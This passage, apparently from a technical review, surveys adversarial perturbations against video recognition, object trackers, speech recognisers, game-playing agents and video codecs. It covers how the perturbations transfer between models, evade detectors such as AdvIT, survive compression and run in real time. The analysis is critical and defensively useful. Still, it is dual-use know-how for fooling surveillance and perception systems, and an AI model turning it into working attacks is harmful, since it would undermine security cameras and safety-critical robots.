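| Consecutive, starting one frame early | p4 p1 p2 p3 | Yes |
| Every second frame | p1 p3 p1 p3 | No |
| Every third frame | p1 p4 p3 p2 | No |
| Every fourth frame | p1 p1 p1 p1 | No |
| Every fifth frame | p1 p2 p3 p4 | Yes |
| Consecutive, with one frame lost | p1 p2 p4 p1 | No |

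Reading every second frame removes half of the pattern, and reading every third plays it backwards. When a frame is lost, the offset changes for the rest of the clip. Shift training prepares the pattern for any constant offset but not for an offset that changes within the clip.

A pattern may still work in a version it wasn't trained on, just as the aligned pattern often still worked when shifted. A white-box attacker who knows that the system reads every second frame could also include this in training, and training against SlowFast would automatically account for its internal skipping. The problem is harder when the sampling is unknown or irregular, for example because a busy network drops frames. It disappears if the attacker can add the pattern after the system has chosen its frames. Repeating a single frame of the pattern also avoids it, because any selection of frames then carries the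 same pattern.

Li and colleagues didn't test changed frame rates, dropped frames or sparse sampling, and apparently nobody has published such a test of a cyclic-shift perturbation against an action classifier. The closest experiment uses a defence by Hwang, Zhang and colleagues that replaces short runs of frames with other runs from the same video, so some frames appear twice and others disappear. The defence then combines the predictions from several of these random rearrangements.

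With ten rearrangements, this raised accuracy against perturbations made for individual videos from 0.3% to 94.1% for I3D and from 2.3% to 89.1% for SlowFast. It was less effective for ir-CSN, which reached 70.3%, and for X3D, a compact 16-frame model, which reached only 37.6%. Perturbations for these two models often keep working when moved to a nearby frame. Changing the timing can therefore make an ordinary perturbation ineffective, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. A perturbation trained on every shift might withstand rearrangement better, because it already has to work with each of its frames in each position.

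*Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* comes closer to testing a loop, though on video-generation encoders. The researchers computed perturbations independently for each frame and then edited the videos in seven ways, including randomly dropping 30% of the frames and halving the frame rate before restoring the original length. Every edit removed almost all of the perturbations' effect.

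They then trained a nine-frame loop on windows with random starting points, building each pattern frame from the average of the earlier ones plus a small part of its own. They tested it against three filters that blur a video across frames, and scored how closely a face generated from the protected videos resembled the real person. Without protection, the score was 0.623. With the loop, it was 0.160 before filtering and between 0.097 and 0.136 afterwards. With a perturbation optimised for each video separately, it was 0.001 before filtering but rose to between 0.463 and 0.503 afterwards.

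Blurring differs from skipping frames, so this doesn't show how sparse sampling would affect the loop. But a pattern whose frames resemble one another should lose less of its effect when some are skipped, so Li and colleagues' circular pattern for lipstick clips would probably survive a change of frame rate better than their patterns for hand gestures, which vary more from frame to frame.

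## Does a perturbation carry over to models its maker never saw?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker computed the perturbation on the network it was meant to fool. An outsider without access to the network behind a camera has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate network and hope that it transfers.

Perturbations often don't carry over to other models. Kim and colleagues computed ordinary universal perturbations on three video classifiers, with a budget of 16, and added them to UCF101 clips. Each perturbation caused errors on 94.5% to 98.9% of the clips in the model it came from, but on only 20% or 21% on average in five other models. One perturbation came from a non-local network, in which every point of the clip can influence every other. With that perturbation added, TPN-101, which combines features from several speeds of motion, mislabeled 5.5% of the clips. TPN-101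 mislabels about 6.4% of UCF101 clips without a perturbation, so this one apparently had no effect on it.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, offer an explanation. They ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics clips by their importance to each of six models, for example by blacking out one frame and measuring how much the loss rose. The models' rankings had little in common. A perturbation that concentrates on the frames its surrogate relies on can therefore miss the frames that matter to the target.

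Their remedy is to shift the video and the perturbation together by a few frames, compute the gradient, shift it back and average over several shifts, which partly cancels the surrogate's bias toward certain positions. On average, this fooled unseen models on 61.56% of Kinetics videos and 48.60% of UCF101 videos, but it needs a new perturbation for each video. When Kim and colleagues turned it into a universal attack, the average error rate on other models rose from 21% to 34% for perturbations made on SlowFast-101 but fell from 21% to 13% for those made on TPN-101.

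### Noise with only a few settings

A perturbation with 602,112 adjustable values can adapt closely to the quirks of one surrogate model. *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced U3D, an attack with only three or five adjustable values. U3D uses procedural noise, the kind of texture that computer graphics programs generate from a formula to make surfaces look natural.

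One version builds on Perlin noise, a smooth random function p that rises and falls gently in all directions. For the pixel at position (x, y) in frame t, the attack adds up several layers of it:

N(x, y, t) = Σ from ℓ=0 to Λ of p(2^ℓ·x/λx, 2^ℓ·y/λy, 2^ℓ·t/λt)

The wavelengths λx, λy and λt set how quickly the broadest layer changes across the picture and over time, and each layer after that changes twice as fast as the one before. If λx is 64, the layers vary over about 64, 32 and 16 pixels, and so on. The final value is sin(2πφ·N). The sine keeps it within fixed limits and turns gradual changes into bands. The attacker chooses only the three wavelengths, the number of layers Λ and the band setting φ.

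The other version scatters small striped blobs over each frame, turns them in random directions and adds them up. Each blob is a Gabor kernel:

g(x, y, t) = K·exp(−πσ²(x² + y² + t²))·cos[2πF(x′ + y′ + t′)]

K is the strength of the blob, σ sets how quickly it fades with distance from its centre, and F sets how fine the stripes are. The primed coordinates are the original ones after rotating the blob. Because time enters both formulas in the same way as space, the texture drifts smoothly from frame to frame instead of flickering.

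To choose the settings s, the attacker looks for the noise that disturbs the surrogate's internal features most:

maximise over s: E[Σ_d ‖P(f_d(v)) − P(f_d(v + Trans(ξ, τ)))‖], with ξ = N(T; s) and ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ ε

In this formula, v is a training video, ξ is the noise pattern of T frames, and f_d gives the features in layer d of the surrogate. Trans shifts the repeating pattern by τ frames, like Roll in the circular attack, and E averages over videos and shifts. P replaces each feature with the square root of its size and keeps its sign, so a feature of 100 counts as 10 and a few very large features can't dominate the sum. The formula doesn't use the true labels. The attacker hopes that a pattern that badly distorts one network's features will also distort those of other networks.

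With so few settings, the attacker doesn't need gradients. Particle swarm optimisation starts with 20 random choices of settings. In each round, it moves every choice towards a mixture of the best settings that choice has reached so far and the best that any of the 20 has reached. Xie and colleagues ran 40 rounds, which took 13 or 14 minutes. Three other general-purpose search methods gave results within about three percentage points of particle swarm's, so the choice of method matters little.

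### How much comes from the noise itself?

For the main test, Xie and colleagues used C3D as the surrogate, 500 videos from HMDB51 (a collection of 6,766 clips of 51 actions), and a budget of 8. They then attacked C3D and I3D on two other collections, UCF101 for action classification and UCF-Crime for anomaly detection. The table gives the success rates.

| Perturbation | C3D, UCF101 | C3D, UCF-Crime | I3D, UCF101 | I3D, UCF-Crime |
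|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random value for each pixel | 5.3% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Procedural noise, random settings | 43.2% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 51.8% |
| Li and colleagues' perturbation | 80.2% | 83.6% | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| U3D, Perlin version | 82.6% | 92.1% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| U3D, Gabor version | 85.4% | 93.4% | 82.9% | 90.2% |

On I3D with UCF101, the step from pixel-by-pixel noise to procedural noise adds about 39 percentage points, and the search for good settings adds another 40 to 43. The noise family and the optimisation therefore contribute about equally. On UCF-Crime, the noise family contributes more. There, procedural noise with random settings even did better against I3D than the perturbation by Li and colleagues, and it requires no surrogate at all. (That comparison is a little unfair to the older attack, which was built for C3D alone.)

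The procedural noise's advantage over random noise more likely comes from its smoothness than its strength. Random values spread evenly between −8 and 8 have a mean squared change of about 21, while all the U3D patterns stayed below 20. In the toy linear model, pixel-by-pixel noise has almost no effect because its contributions cancel. A smooth texture pushes neighbouring pixels the same way, so a filter that adds up a small neighbourhood still responds to it.

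The pattern also doesn't need to be synchronized with the video. When Xie and colleagues started it at ten different times in each video, the success rates fell by less than two percentage points.

A broader test of transfer used five classifiers, each in turn as surrogate and target. These were C3D, I3D, a network that processes frames separately and merges their features, one that passes the features to a recurrent network, and one with a separate branch for motion. On UCF101, between 81.2% and 97.4% of the videos that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target. This measure makes the attack look stronger because it leaves out the videos that failed to fool the surrogate. Letting the attacker query the target up to 4,000 times raised success only slightly.

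Some of these figures are doubtful, because the paper prints several of them twice under different descriptions. The four U3D results for I3D in the table above supposedly come from a C3D surrogate, but an appendix lists nearly the same results for patterns computed on I3D itself. Three of the four are identical, and the last is 90.5% instead of 90.2%. If the appendix is right, these results don't measure transfer. In the broader test, a Perlin pattern learned from UCF101 fooled C3D on 88.4% of other UCF101 videos, and about 93.4% of the videos that fooled C3D also fooled I3D. That implies a similar level of transfer, with I3D fooled on at least 83% of the videos. But one row of four transfer rates for UCF101 also appears unchanged among the results for UCF-Crime. U3D outperforms older perturbations by enough that the general finding probably holds, but the exact rates need an independent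 replication.

### Can viewers or software notice it?

Xie and colleagues asked 87 students whether they saw a difference between paired videos, and 74 replied. In 386 pairs, one video contained U3D noise. The students saw no difference in 372 of these pairs (96.4%). They reported a difference in the other 3.6%, not much more than the 2.0% they reported for pairs of identical videos. By contrast, they spotted 85.4% of the videos with the perturbation by Li and colleagues.

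The study tested casual viewers who had an untouched copy for comparison, which should make a difference easier to see. Security staff don't have such a copy, but they may watch the same scene for months. They may also notice the system's wrong answers, because U3D causes it to put videos in more or less arbitrary classes and has no equivalent of the dual-purpose loss.

Software could instead try to detect the perturbation. AdvIT, a detector for video attacks, estimates the motion between frames, uses it to predict a frame from the ones before it, and flags the video if the real frame differs too much from the prediction. Xie and colleagues measured how often AdvIT scored a perturbed video as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was between 54.2% and 64.8% for U3D, but above 97% for the perturbation by Li and colleagues and for two attacks that compute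 a separate perturbation for each video. AdvIT relies on the perturbation changing abruptly from frame to frame, and U3D's noise changes smoothly.

A defender who knows about the noise does better. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed videos to the training data, had these effects on C3D with UCF101:

| Training | Accuracy on clean video | Success of Perlin version | Success of Gabor version |
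|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.2% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| With general universal perturbations | 78.5% | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| With U3D noise | 77.2% | 42.7% | 45.3% |

Training on this same noise roughly halved the attack's success rate but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. It helped less on UCF-Crime, where the attack still succeeded 62.7% to 65.3% of the time against C3D. Xie and colleagues point out that a real defender would rarely know the attacker's formula. However, they also reused patterns computed on the original C3D instead of searching for new settings against the retrained network. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained an image network and then computed a fresh pattern, the attack regained much of its success, so these figures may overstate the protection.

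A detector trained on the noise caught only 44.5% to 56.5% of perturbed videos and falsely flagged 4.2% to 8.2% of clean ones. Two defences with mathematical guarantees also failed. One of them, randomised smoothing, averages predictions over many noisy copies of the input. It left C3D with 14.5% accuracy under the Perlin version, compared with 67.4% on clean video. The perturbations were larger than the guarantees covered, so these results don't contradict the guarantees.

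A simpler defence might suit security cameras better. Xie and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, storing a picture of the unchanging background and comparing new frames with it, since a drifting texture should then stand out.

### Perturbations made from still images

Kim and colleagues avoid overfitting to a video model by not using one. Their surrogate is an image classifier, and their training data are 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, ten for each of its 1,000 classes. They add all 32 frames of the perturbation to the same photograph, which produces a motionless "video" with a changing disturbance. For pattern frame n and photograph x, they minimise

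Σ_k Sim(F(x + η_k), F(x + δ_n)) + Σ_j Sim(F(x + δ_n), F(x + δ_{n+j}))

F stands for the features in one layer of the image classifier, and Sim is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point the same way. The first sum pushes the features of the perturbed photograph away from those of the original. It uses four copies of the original with different random noise η_k to keep the pattern from fitting individual photographs too closely. The second sum compares each perturbed frame with its neighbours one and two places away and pushes their features apart. Neighbouring frames in real video have nearly the same features, but the perturbed frames look to a video model like a rapid series of unrelated pictures.

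A perturbation made with a ResNet-101 image classifier as the surrogate and a budget of 16 caused average error rates of 79.31% on Kinetics and 51.96% on UCF101 across six video models, none of which it was trained on. An earlier attack that uses image features but ignores time reached 65.90% and 30.48% after the researchers adapted it into a universal version. Comparing neighbouring frames helped more than using the same computation for extra random noise. The Kinetics average fell to 73.41% with VGG16 as the surrogate and 64.83% with the small SqueezeNet. Using video frames instead of photographs made almost no difference.

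Part of the gap between the two collections comes from videos the models mislabel even without a perturbation, 28.6% on Kinetics and 9.6% on UCF101, which the error rates appear to include. If those videos stay wrong under attack, the perturbation turns about 71% of the correct answers wrong on Kinetics and 47% on UCF101. The UCF101 figure is still far above what perturbations made from video models achieve on unfamiliar models.

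We can't tell whether Kim and colleagues' attack transfers better than U3D, because they allowed twice the budget, attacked different models, and didn't include U3D in their comparisons. U3D escapes AdvIT because its frames change smoothly. Kim and colleagues deliberately make successive frames dissimilar, so a detector like AdvIT would probably catch their pattern more easily, though they don't report testing this.

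Cross-modal attacks carry perturbations from one kind of data to another, such as from images to video. In *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation*, Zhang, Sun and Fang (2026) combine these attacks with the generator approach, using a network designed to take time into account.

### Newer video models

The targets in these experiments are mostly convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer video classifiers are transformers, which divide a clip into patches and learn which patches to relate. Xie and colleagues expected U3D to work on future architectures too, but left testing this for later work.

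Some evidence suggests that transfer between convolutional networks and transformers is harder. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) presents an attack that alters each video separately with a diffusion model and has no fixed pixel budget. With a convolutional surrogate, the attack beat the best earlier method by 40 to 42 percentage points on three convolutional targets, but by only 6.75 points on TimeSformer, a transformer. These margins show that the attack lost most of its advantage on the transformer, but not how often it succeeded.

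Transformers are vulnerable when the attacker can use their gradients directly. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) attacked 19 classifiers on 100 Kinetics videos with a white-box budget of 8. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate was 66.1% for TimeSformer, 62.0% for Video Swin and 66.0% for VideoMAEv2. Convolutional models ranged more widely, from 54.9% for TSM to 76.9% for R(2+1)D. How a model combines evidence across frames seemed to matter more than whether it was a transformer. The software's 14 attacks include universal perturbations, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. The paper therefore shows that current models have weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a perturbation made on another model would exploit them.

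The benchmark also casts doubt on shuffling frames, the defence that worked well for I3D in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. In tests that generally let the attack take the defence into account, the models were 5.3% accurate against a standard iterative attack with shuffling and 5.2% accurate without any defence.

Transfer may also become easier because many systems now start from the same public model. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies video foundation models, large networks that developers download and adapt to their own tasks. The attacker doesn't know the task or the developer's data but can download the same foundation model and look for changes to a video that push the model's features far from their clean values.

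How well this works depends on what the developer changed. If the developer keeps the foundation model frozen and only adds a new output stage, that stage receives exactly the corrupted features that the attacker computed. If the developer retrains the whole network, the gradients of the two versions drift apart. For a network of two blocks, let J₁ and J₂ describe how each block responds to small changes in its input, and H₁ and H₂ how retraining alters those responses. The combined response then changes by

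(J₂ + H₂)(J₁ + H₁) − J₂J₁ = J₂H₁ + H₂J₁ + H₂H₁

More blocks add more such terms, so modest changes in each block can add up to a large mismatch. Lu and colleagues try to reduce this mismatch by comparing clean and perturbed features across frames as well as within them. They report success on 24 video tasks, including some for video-language models. But their attack computes a separate perturbation for each video, so it doesn't suit a live stream.

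## Can an attacker react to the stream as it arrives?

A fixed perturbation stays the same whether the camera shows a cyclist or an empty street, so it is less efficient. The flicker by Pony and colleagues had to be much stronger when a single pattern was used for all videos. An attacker who chose each change based on the frames that had already arrived might not need as strong a perturbation.

### What the attacker can know

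*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* writes the constraint as a formula. For a stream x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the perturbation at time t is

r_t = g(x₁, …, x_{t−d−1}) if t > d + 1, and 0 otherwise

Here g is the attacker's method, and d is how many frames it takes to compute a perturbation and insert it into the stream. With no delay, the perturbation for frame 10 can depend on frames 1 to 9. With a delay of two frames, about 67 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, it can depend only on frames 1 to 7. Within this limit, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer.

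An attacker with access to the digital feed may be able to see frame t before altering it, as under the milder constraint described earlier, but an attacker who uses light or sound can't.

A fixed perturbation also satisfies the formula, since g can ignore the frames. The best reactive attack is therefore at least as strong in theory as the best fixed one, but in practice the attacker has to find a good g that runs fast enough to keep up with the stream.

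### Imitating an attacker who sees everything

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, by Gong and colleagues, first describes the task as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But the reward comes only at the end, when the model gives its answer, so it is hard to tell which earlier choices helped. The paper therefore uses imitation. A slow, conventional attack (the "expert") computes a perturbation for each complete training recording. A recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, then learns to predict the expert's choices from only the part of a recording that has arrived so far.

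They tested this on speech, not video, by attacking a model that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop", in one-second recordings. The perturbation was five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, so the attacker only had to decide when to play them. The attacker's network revised its five planned times every hundredth of a second and played each burst when its time came. At the loudest setting, it changed the model's answer for 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best expert.

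Little of the network's timing error comes from not knowing the future. Its bursts were 0.114 seconds from the expert's times on average, and its estimates were still off by 0.109 seconds after it had received the whole recording. The expert is hard to imitate because its random search can give different answers for the same recording. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) also uses imitation learning when the future is unknown, but on Wi-Fi signals that reveal people's movements.

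*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) trains a network directly against a speech recogniser, without an expert. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of quiet noise to play over what comes next. It learns to produce noise that should work for any likely continuation, without predicting the words.

The share of words that the recogniser got wrong shows how much the forecast matters:

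| Attack | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Optimised for the speech just heard, played over the next part | 20.5% |
| Forecast | 80.2% |
| Optimised with the whole recording available | 100.9% |

(The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser can also insert extra words.)

When Chiquier and colleagues played noise made for one speaker over another speaker's words, the error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so the forecasts were specific to the speech. This also makes them fragile, and the attack weakened when the noise arrived later than planned.

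### Carrying a perturbation from frame to frame

Neighbouring video frames usually look alike, so a slightly outdated perturbation may still be useful. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019) used this similarity in *SPARK* to attack object trackers, and tested the attack on video. These trackers compare each new frame with a picture of the object from the first frame, score many candidate boxes and choose the one with the highest score. The attacker wants the tracker to follow a false path.

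Reusing a perturbation unchanged didn't work well. A standard attack that ran ten optimisation steps on every frame put the tracker on the false path in 69.6% of frames. When Guo and colleagues instead computed a new perturbation for about one frame in ten, chosen at random, and reused it on the frames in between, the figure fell to 17.8%.

SPARK keeps the previous perturbation and adds a small correction:

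E_t = E_{t−1} + ε_t

E_t is the perturbation for frame t, and ε_t is the correction. To find the correction, the attacker lowers

(score of the correct box) − (highest score of any box at the false position)

Once this value is negative, the tracker ranks the false position higher. A penalty keeps the corrections small and limits them to few places and times. Because the previous perturbation is a good starting point, two steps are usually enough. Every 30 frames, the attack starts again without the previous perturbation and takes ten steps.

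On the 100 videos in OTB100, SPARK put the smallest tracker within 20 pixels of the false path in 74.6% of frames, compared with 38.8% for the standard attack with the same number of steps. (One table in the paper gives 78.9% for SPARK, but that figure seems to come from a different test, in which the attack only had to make the tracker lose the object.) Against a larger tracker built on ResNet-50, SPARK's success rate was only 23.8%. Perturbations computed on one tracker had success rates of only 6% to 7% on others.

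SPARK took 62.1 milliseconds per frame on average, nearly twice the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second. On that hardware, it would have fallen behind an ordinary live stream, even though it was designed for live streams. Its ten-step restarts must take much longer than the average, since the standard ten-step attack took 326 milliseconds. Newer hardware should narrow the gap. The attacker also needs access to the digital feed, because SPARK computes its perturbation from the current frame.

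Guo and colleagues argue that universal perturbations often fail against trackers because each user selects a different object. Shen and colleagues did succeed with a fixed pattern against SAM3, but it only had to disrupt the tracking. Steering a tracker along a chosen path is harder, because the right perturbation depends on where the object is and where the attacker wants the tracker's box to go next.

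*Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) offers a compromise in which a generator takes the picture of the object and produces one perturbation in 8 milliseconds, which the attacker reuses on later frames. To steer the tracker, the attacker prepares a few perturbations in advance for different directions, and can then respond to events without further optimisation.

### Choosing which frames to attack

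An attacker can also react by waiting for a good moment. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who can alter only k of the n items in a stream, perhaps because every altered item increases the risk of detection. Each item arrives once, and the attacker has to decide immediately whether to attack it.

Choosing which frame to attack resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer tries to hire the best of several candidates who arrive in random order and can't be called back. Suppose the attacker can alter one frame out of 100 and can measure how vulnerable each frame is as it arrives. The best rule is to let 37 frames pass and then attack the first one that is more vulnerable than all the frames before it.

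If the most vulnerable frame is at position j, after the first 37, the rule finds it only if no frame in between triggers the attack. This means that the most vulnerable of the earlier j − 1 frames must be among the first 37, which has a probability of 37/(j − 1). Averaging over all 100 positions gives

(1/100) × Σ from j=38 to 100 of 37/(j − 1) ≈ 0.371

The attacker finds the best frame about 37% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. In another 37% of cases, the best frame is among those the attacker let pass, so no later frame beats it. In the remaining 26%, the attacker picks a weaker frame before the best one arrives.

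For larger k, Mladenovic and colleagues propose a rule called VIRTUAL+. The attacker watches for a while and lists the k most vulnerable items so far. The attacker then alters any new item that is more vulnerable than the least vulnerable one on the list, updates the list, and stops after k attacks. The attacker estimates vulnerability with a surrogate model.

They tested the rule on shuffled still images, not on video. With 1,000 attacks on ImageNet, a one-step perturbation succeeded on 65.0% of randomly chosen images and 95.8% of those chosen by VIRTUAL+. Choosing images with full knowledge of the stream and the target model gave 96.2%. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, against a model trained to resist attacks, the rule raised success from 32.6% to 96.5% for 100 attacks. Some of this gain may come from images the model would have misclassified anyway, because the measure counts every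 wrong answer.

These results probably don't apply directly to video. The theory assumes that inputs arrive in random order, but vulnerable frames are likely to be clustered together. At 30 frames a second, the first 37 frames last just over a second and may all show the same scene. A video classifier also combines many frames, and often several predictions, so altering one frame may achieve little. The rule might be more useful for deciding when to begin a longer attack.

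### Is reacting worth the cost?

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compare fixed and reactive perturbations directly. Their targets are programs that play Atari games by looking at four recent frames at a time. The games run at 60 frames a second, which leaves the attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame. These are the costs for the game Pong:

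| Perturbation | Preparation | Time while the game runs | Must alter frames already stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a different pattern for each of the four frames | 11–42 s | 0.027 ms | No |
| Fixed, with the same pattern for every frame | 56–138 s | 0.027 ms | No |
| New for each group of four frames, one step | None | 1.3–2.1 ms | Yes |
| Computed once per game from its opening frames | None | 5.3–7.2 s | No |

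The one-step attack is fast enough, but it needs all four frames before it can compute a perturbation. By then, the game-playing program has already stored the earlier frames, so the attacker would have to change them in the program's memory. A video classifier with a 16-frame window creates the same problem, and a C3D clip also has about 21 times as many values as the four small grey frames used here.

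The one-step attack was the most effective overall, but its advantage mattered only when the allowed pixel changes were small. At 1% of the pixel range, the fixed perturbations also ruined the programs' play in nearly every test. They did better than the one-step attack against one defence, which predicts the current frame from earlier ones and checks whether the program would choose a different action. With this defence, the Pong program got a perfect score of 21 under the one-step attack but less than 1 under either fixed perturbation in the table.

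Fixed perturbations also need less memory. At one byte per value, a full C3D pattern takes about 0.6 megabytes. An attack like SPARK has to keep a copy of a tracker in memory, along with the intermediate results for computing gradients.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar trade-off on driving video. It adds perturbations that make an object detector report many nonexistent objects, which slows down the tracker that processes the detector's output. The per-frame attack takes 40 to 60 optimisation steps. The smaller detectors need roughly 3 milliseconds per frame on the test computer, so 40 forward passes alone would take about 120 milliseconds, or nearly four frames of video. The fixed version is weaker but needs no optimisation during the drive. On four driving sequences not used in training, it made the tracker take 1.6 to 2.5 times as long on average, depending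 on the detector.

Faster ways of computing perturbations could make reactive attacks more practical. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) estimates the gradient from the network's internal features, which avoids the backward pass. For one-step attacks, this produced about six times as many successful perturbations in the same time, though each attempt was less likely to succeed. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) attacks robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It takes about 0.06 seconds per step, so six steps would last about 11 frames of ordinary video. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) attacks video-language models with a generator, which avoids these repeated steps.

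Some attacks described as real-time don't react to the video at all. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that controls nine infrared lights on a moving object to cause errors in models that estimate motion. During training, a slow search uses camera frames to find good light settings, but in the live attack a small network computes each setting from the previous one, without camera frames. Unless the network includes some randomness, the same starting setting always produces the same sequence, so the attacker could have computed it in advance.

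Precomputed patterns are also still used against robots. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) includes an attack that adds one fixed perturbation to every camera image a surgical robot receives. A fixed pattern is usually more practical for an attacker who only wants to cause errors, because it can be applied in time and doesn't depend on a forecast. Reacting to the stream is more worthwhile when the attacker wants a particular result that depends on the scene, such as moving a tracker's box along a chosen path.

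## Does a perturbation survive video compression?

An uncompressed full-HD stream at 30 frames a second contains about 1.5 billion bits a second, more than most networks can carry. Cameras therefore compress video before sending it, and the receiving server decompresses it before a model processes the frames. Compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers hardly notice, and many adversarial perturbations consist of this kind of detail. If the attacker alters the frames before compression, little of the perturbation may remain after decompression.

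### How a codec discards detail

A codec is a method for encoding and decoding video. The widely used H.264 and its successor H.265 divide a stream into groups of pictures. They store the first frame of each group as a complete picture so that a viewer can join the stream there. They predict the other frames from ones already encoded. For each block of pixels in these frames, the encoder looks for a similar block in another frame, then stores how far the block has moved and the remaining difference (the residual).

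Next, the encoder describes each block of the residual as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. This rounding, called quantisation, causes most of the loss. In H.264 and H.265, a setting from 0 to 51 controls quantisation, as Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Robustness of Neural-Enhanced Video Streaming against Adversarial Attacks*. A higher setting saves bits but gives a coarser picture.

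Suppose the step is 32 and an attacker changes every pixel in an 8 by 8 block by 10. If all the pixels change in the same direction, the whole change goes into the flat tone. That tone shifts by 80, or two and a half steps, so most of the change survives. If the directions are random, the change spreads over all 64 patterns at about 10 each, and a value of 10 on its own rounds to zero. (Rounding can also magnify a change. A strength of 40 rounds to 32, but 50 rounds to 64.)

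Zhou and colleagues argue that the encoder acts as a noise filter against attacks designed without accounting for it. They tested a perturbation aimed at a model that enlarges and sharpens video, and it barely damaged the picture after ordinary H.264 or H.265 encoding. It did serious damage only when the attacker also controlled the encoder's quantisation, which is a much stronger assumption. The test measured picture quality, though, and what remained of the perturbation might still affect a classifier.

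Every codec trades the bit rate R against the distortion D, the difference between the decoded picture and the original. Neural codecs, which replace the hand-designed steps with trained networks, learn to minimise

R + λD

A larger λ gives a better picture and a higher bit rate, much as the quantisation setting does in standard codecs (*Survey on Visual Signal Coding and Processing with Generative Models*, 2024). Researchers usually report picture quality in decibels (dB), and a drop of 3 dB means the mean squared error has doubled.

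### Training a perturbation through the codec

*RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023) included a neural codec in the training loop, so the attacker can calculate how each input pixel affects the bit rate, the decoded picture and a classifier's output. The same calculation is uninformative for the rounding in a standard codec, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. Designers of hidden watermarks face a similar problem, and *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes video compression as the hardest distortion to reproduce in training.

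Let R̄ be the average number of bits per frame in a group of pictures under attack, and D̄ the average difference between the decoded frames and the clean originals. Chang and colleagues define three attacks on the codec:

- **Quality:** maximise D̄ while keeping R̄ close to its clean value, so that network monitoring shows nothing unusual.
- **Bandwidth:** maximise R̄ while keeping D̄ close to its clean value, which can delay the stream or force a lower resolution.
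- **Combined:** maximise R̄ + λD̄, the reverse of the codec's own training objective.

(The paper's final formula for the first two adds the deviation from the clean value instead of subtracting it, which would reward the attacker for straying from that value. This looks like a sign error.)

To fool a classifier as well, the attacker adds another term:

maximise L − β·[F_true(ȳ) − max over other classes c of F_c(ȳ)]

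L is one of the three objectives, ȳ is the decoded clip, F_c is the classifier's probability for class c, and β is 0.1. The bracketed term turns negative once a wrong class has the highest probability.

The universal version is a pattern as long as one group of pictures, usually ten frames, with a perturbation budget of 10. Training starts the pattern at random points, as in the circular attack on C3D, and averages the loss over many videos, four values of λ and three ways of arranging the predictions within a group. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the video, the bit rate or where a group begins.

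The next table compares this universal pattern with perturbations that Chang and colleagues optimised for each video. The attacker has full access to the neural codec, DVC, and the footage is a standard set of test videos.

| Attack | Change in quality | Change in bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, per video | −3.52 dB | +0.7% |
| Quality, universal | −3.05 dB | +19.9% |
| Bandwidth, per video | −0.01 dB | +99.4% |
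| Bandwidth, universal | −0.39 dB | +35.7% |
| Combined, per video | −4.21 dB | +85.3% |
| Combined, universal | −3.10 dB | +33.5% |
| Random noise | −1.53 dB | +16.9% |

The universal pattern lowers quality nearly as much as the per-video patterns do, but it adds far fewer bits when the attack aims to increase bandwidth use. It is also easier to notice, because it raises the bit rate by a fifth when the attack aims to lower quality.

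The paper's headline figures come from its per-video attacks, which reduced quality by up to 5.6 dB, raised the bit rate to as much as about 2.4 times normal and fooled a classifier over 90% of the time. The universal pattern reduced quality by up to 3.54 dB and raised the bit rate to about twice normal on the Jester gestures. With the bandwidth objective, it fooled classifiers on up to 85.4% of UCF101 videos and 87.5% of Jester videos. Only the combined version passed 90%, in a few tests at the highest bit rate.

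Much of the quality loss could be the perturbation itself. Chang and colleagues compare the decoded video with the clean original, so a perturbation that passes through the codec intact counts as distortion. DVC's normal quality on these videos is 31.24 dB, and adding an intact change of 10 to every pixel would lower that by about 4.8 dB, more than any loss in the table. Random noise of similar strength lowers it by only 1.53 dB because the codec removes much of the noise. The perturbations clearly survive compression, but the averages don't show that they make the codec malfunction.

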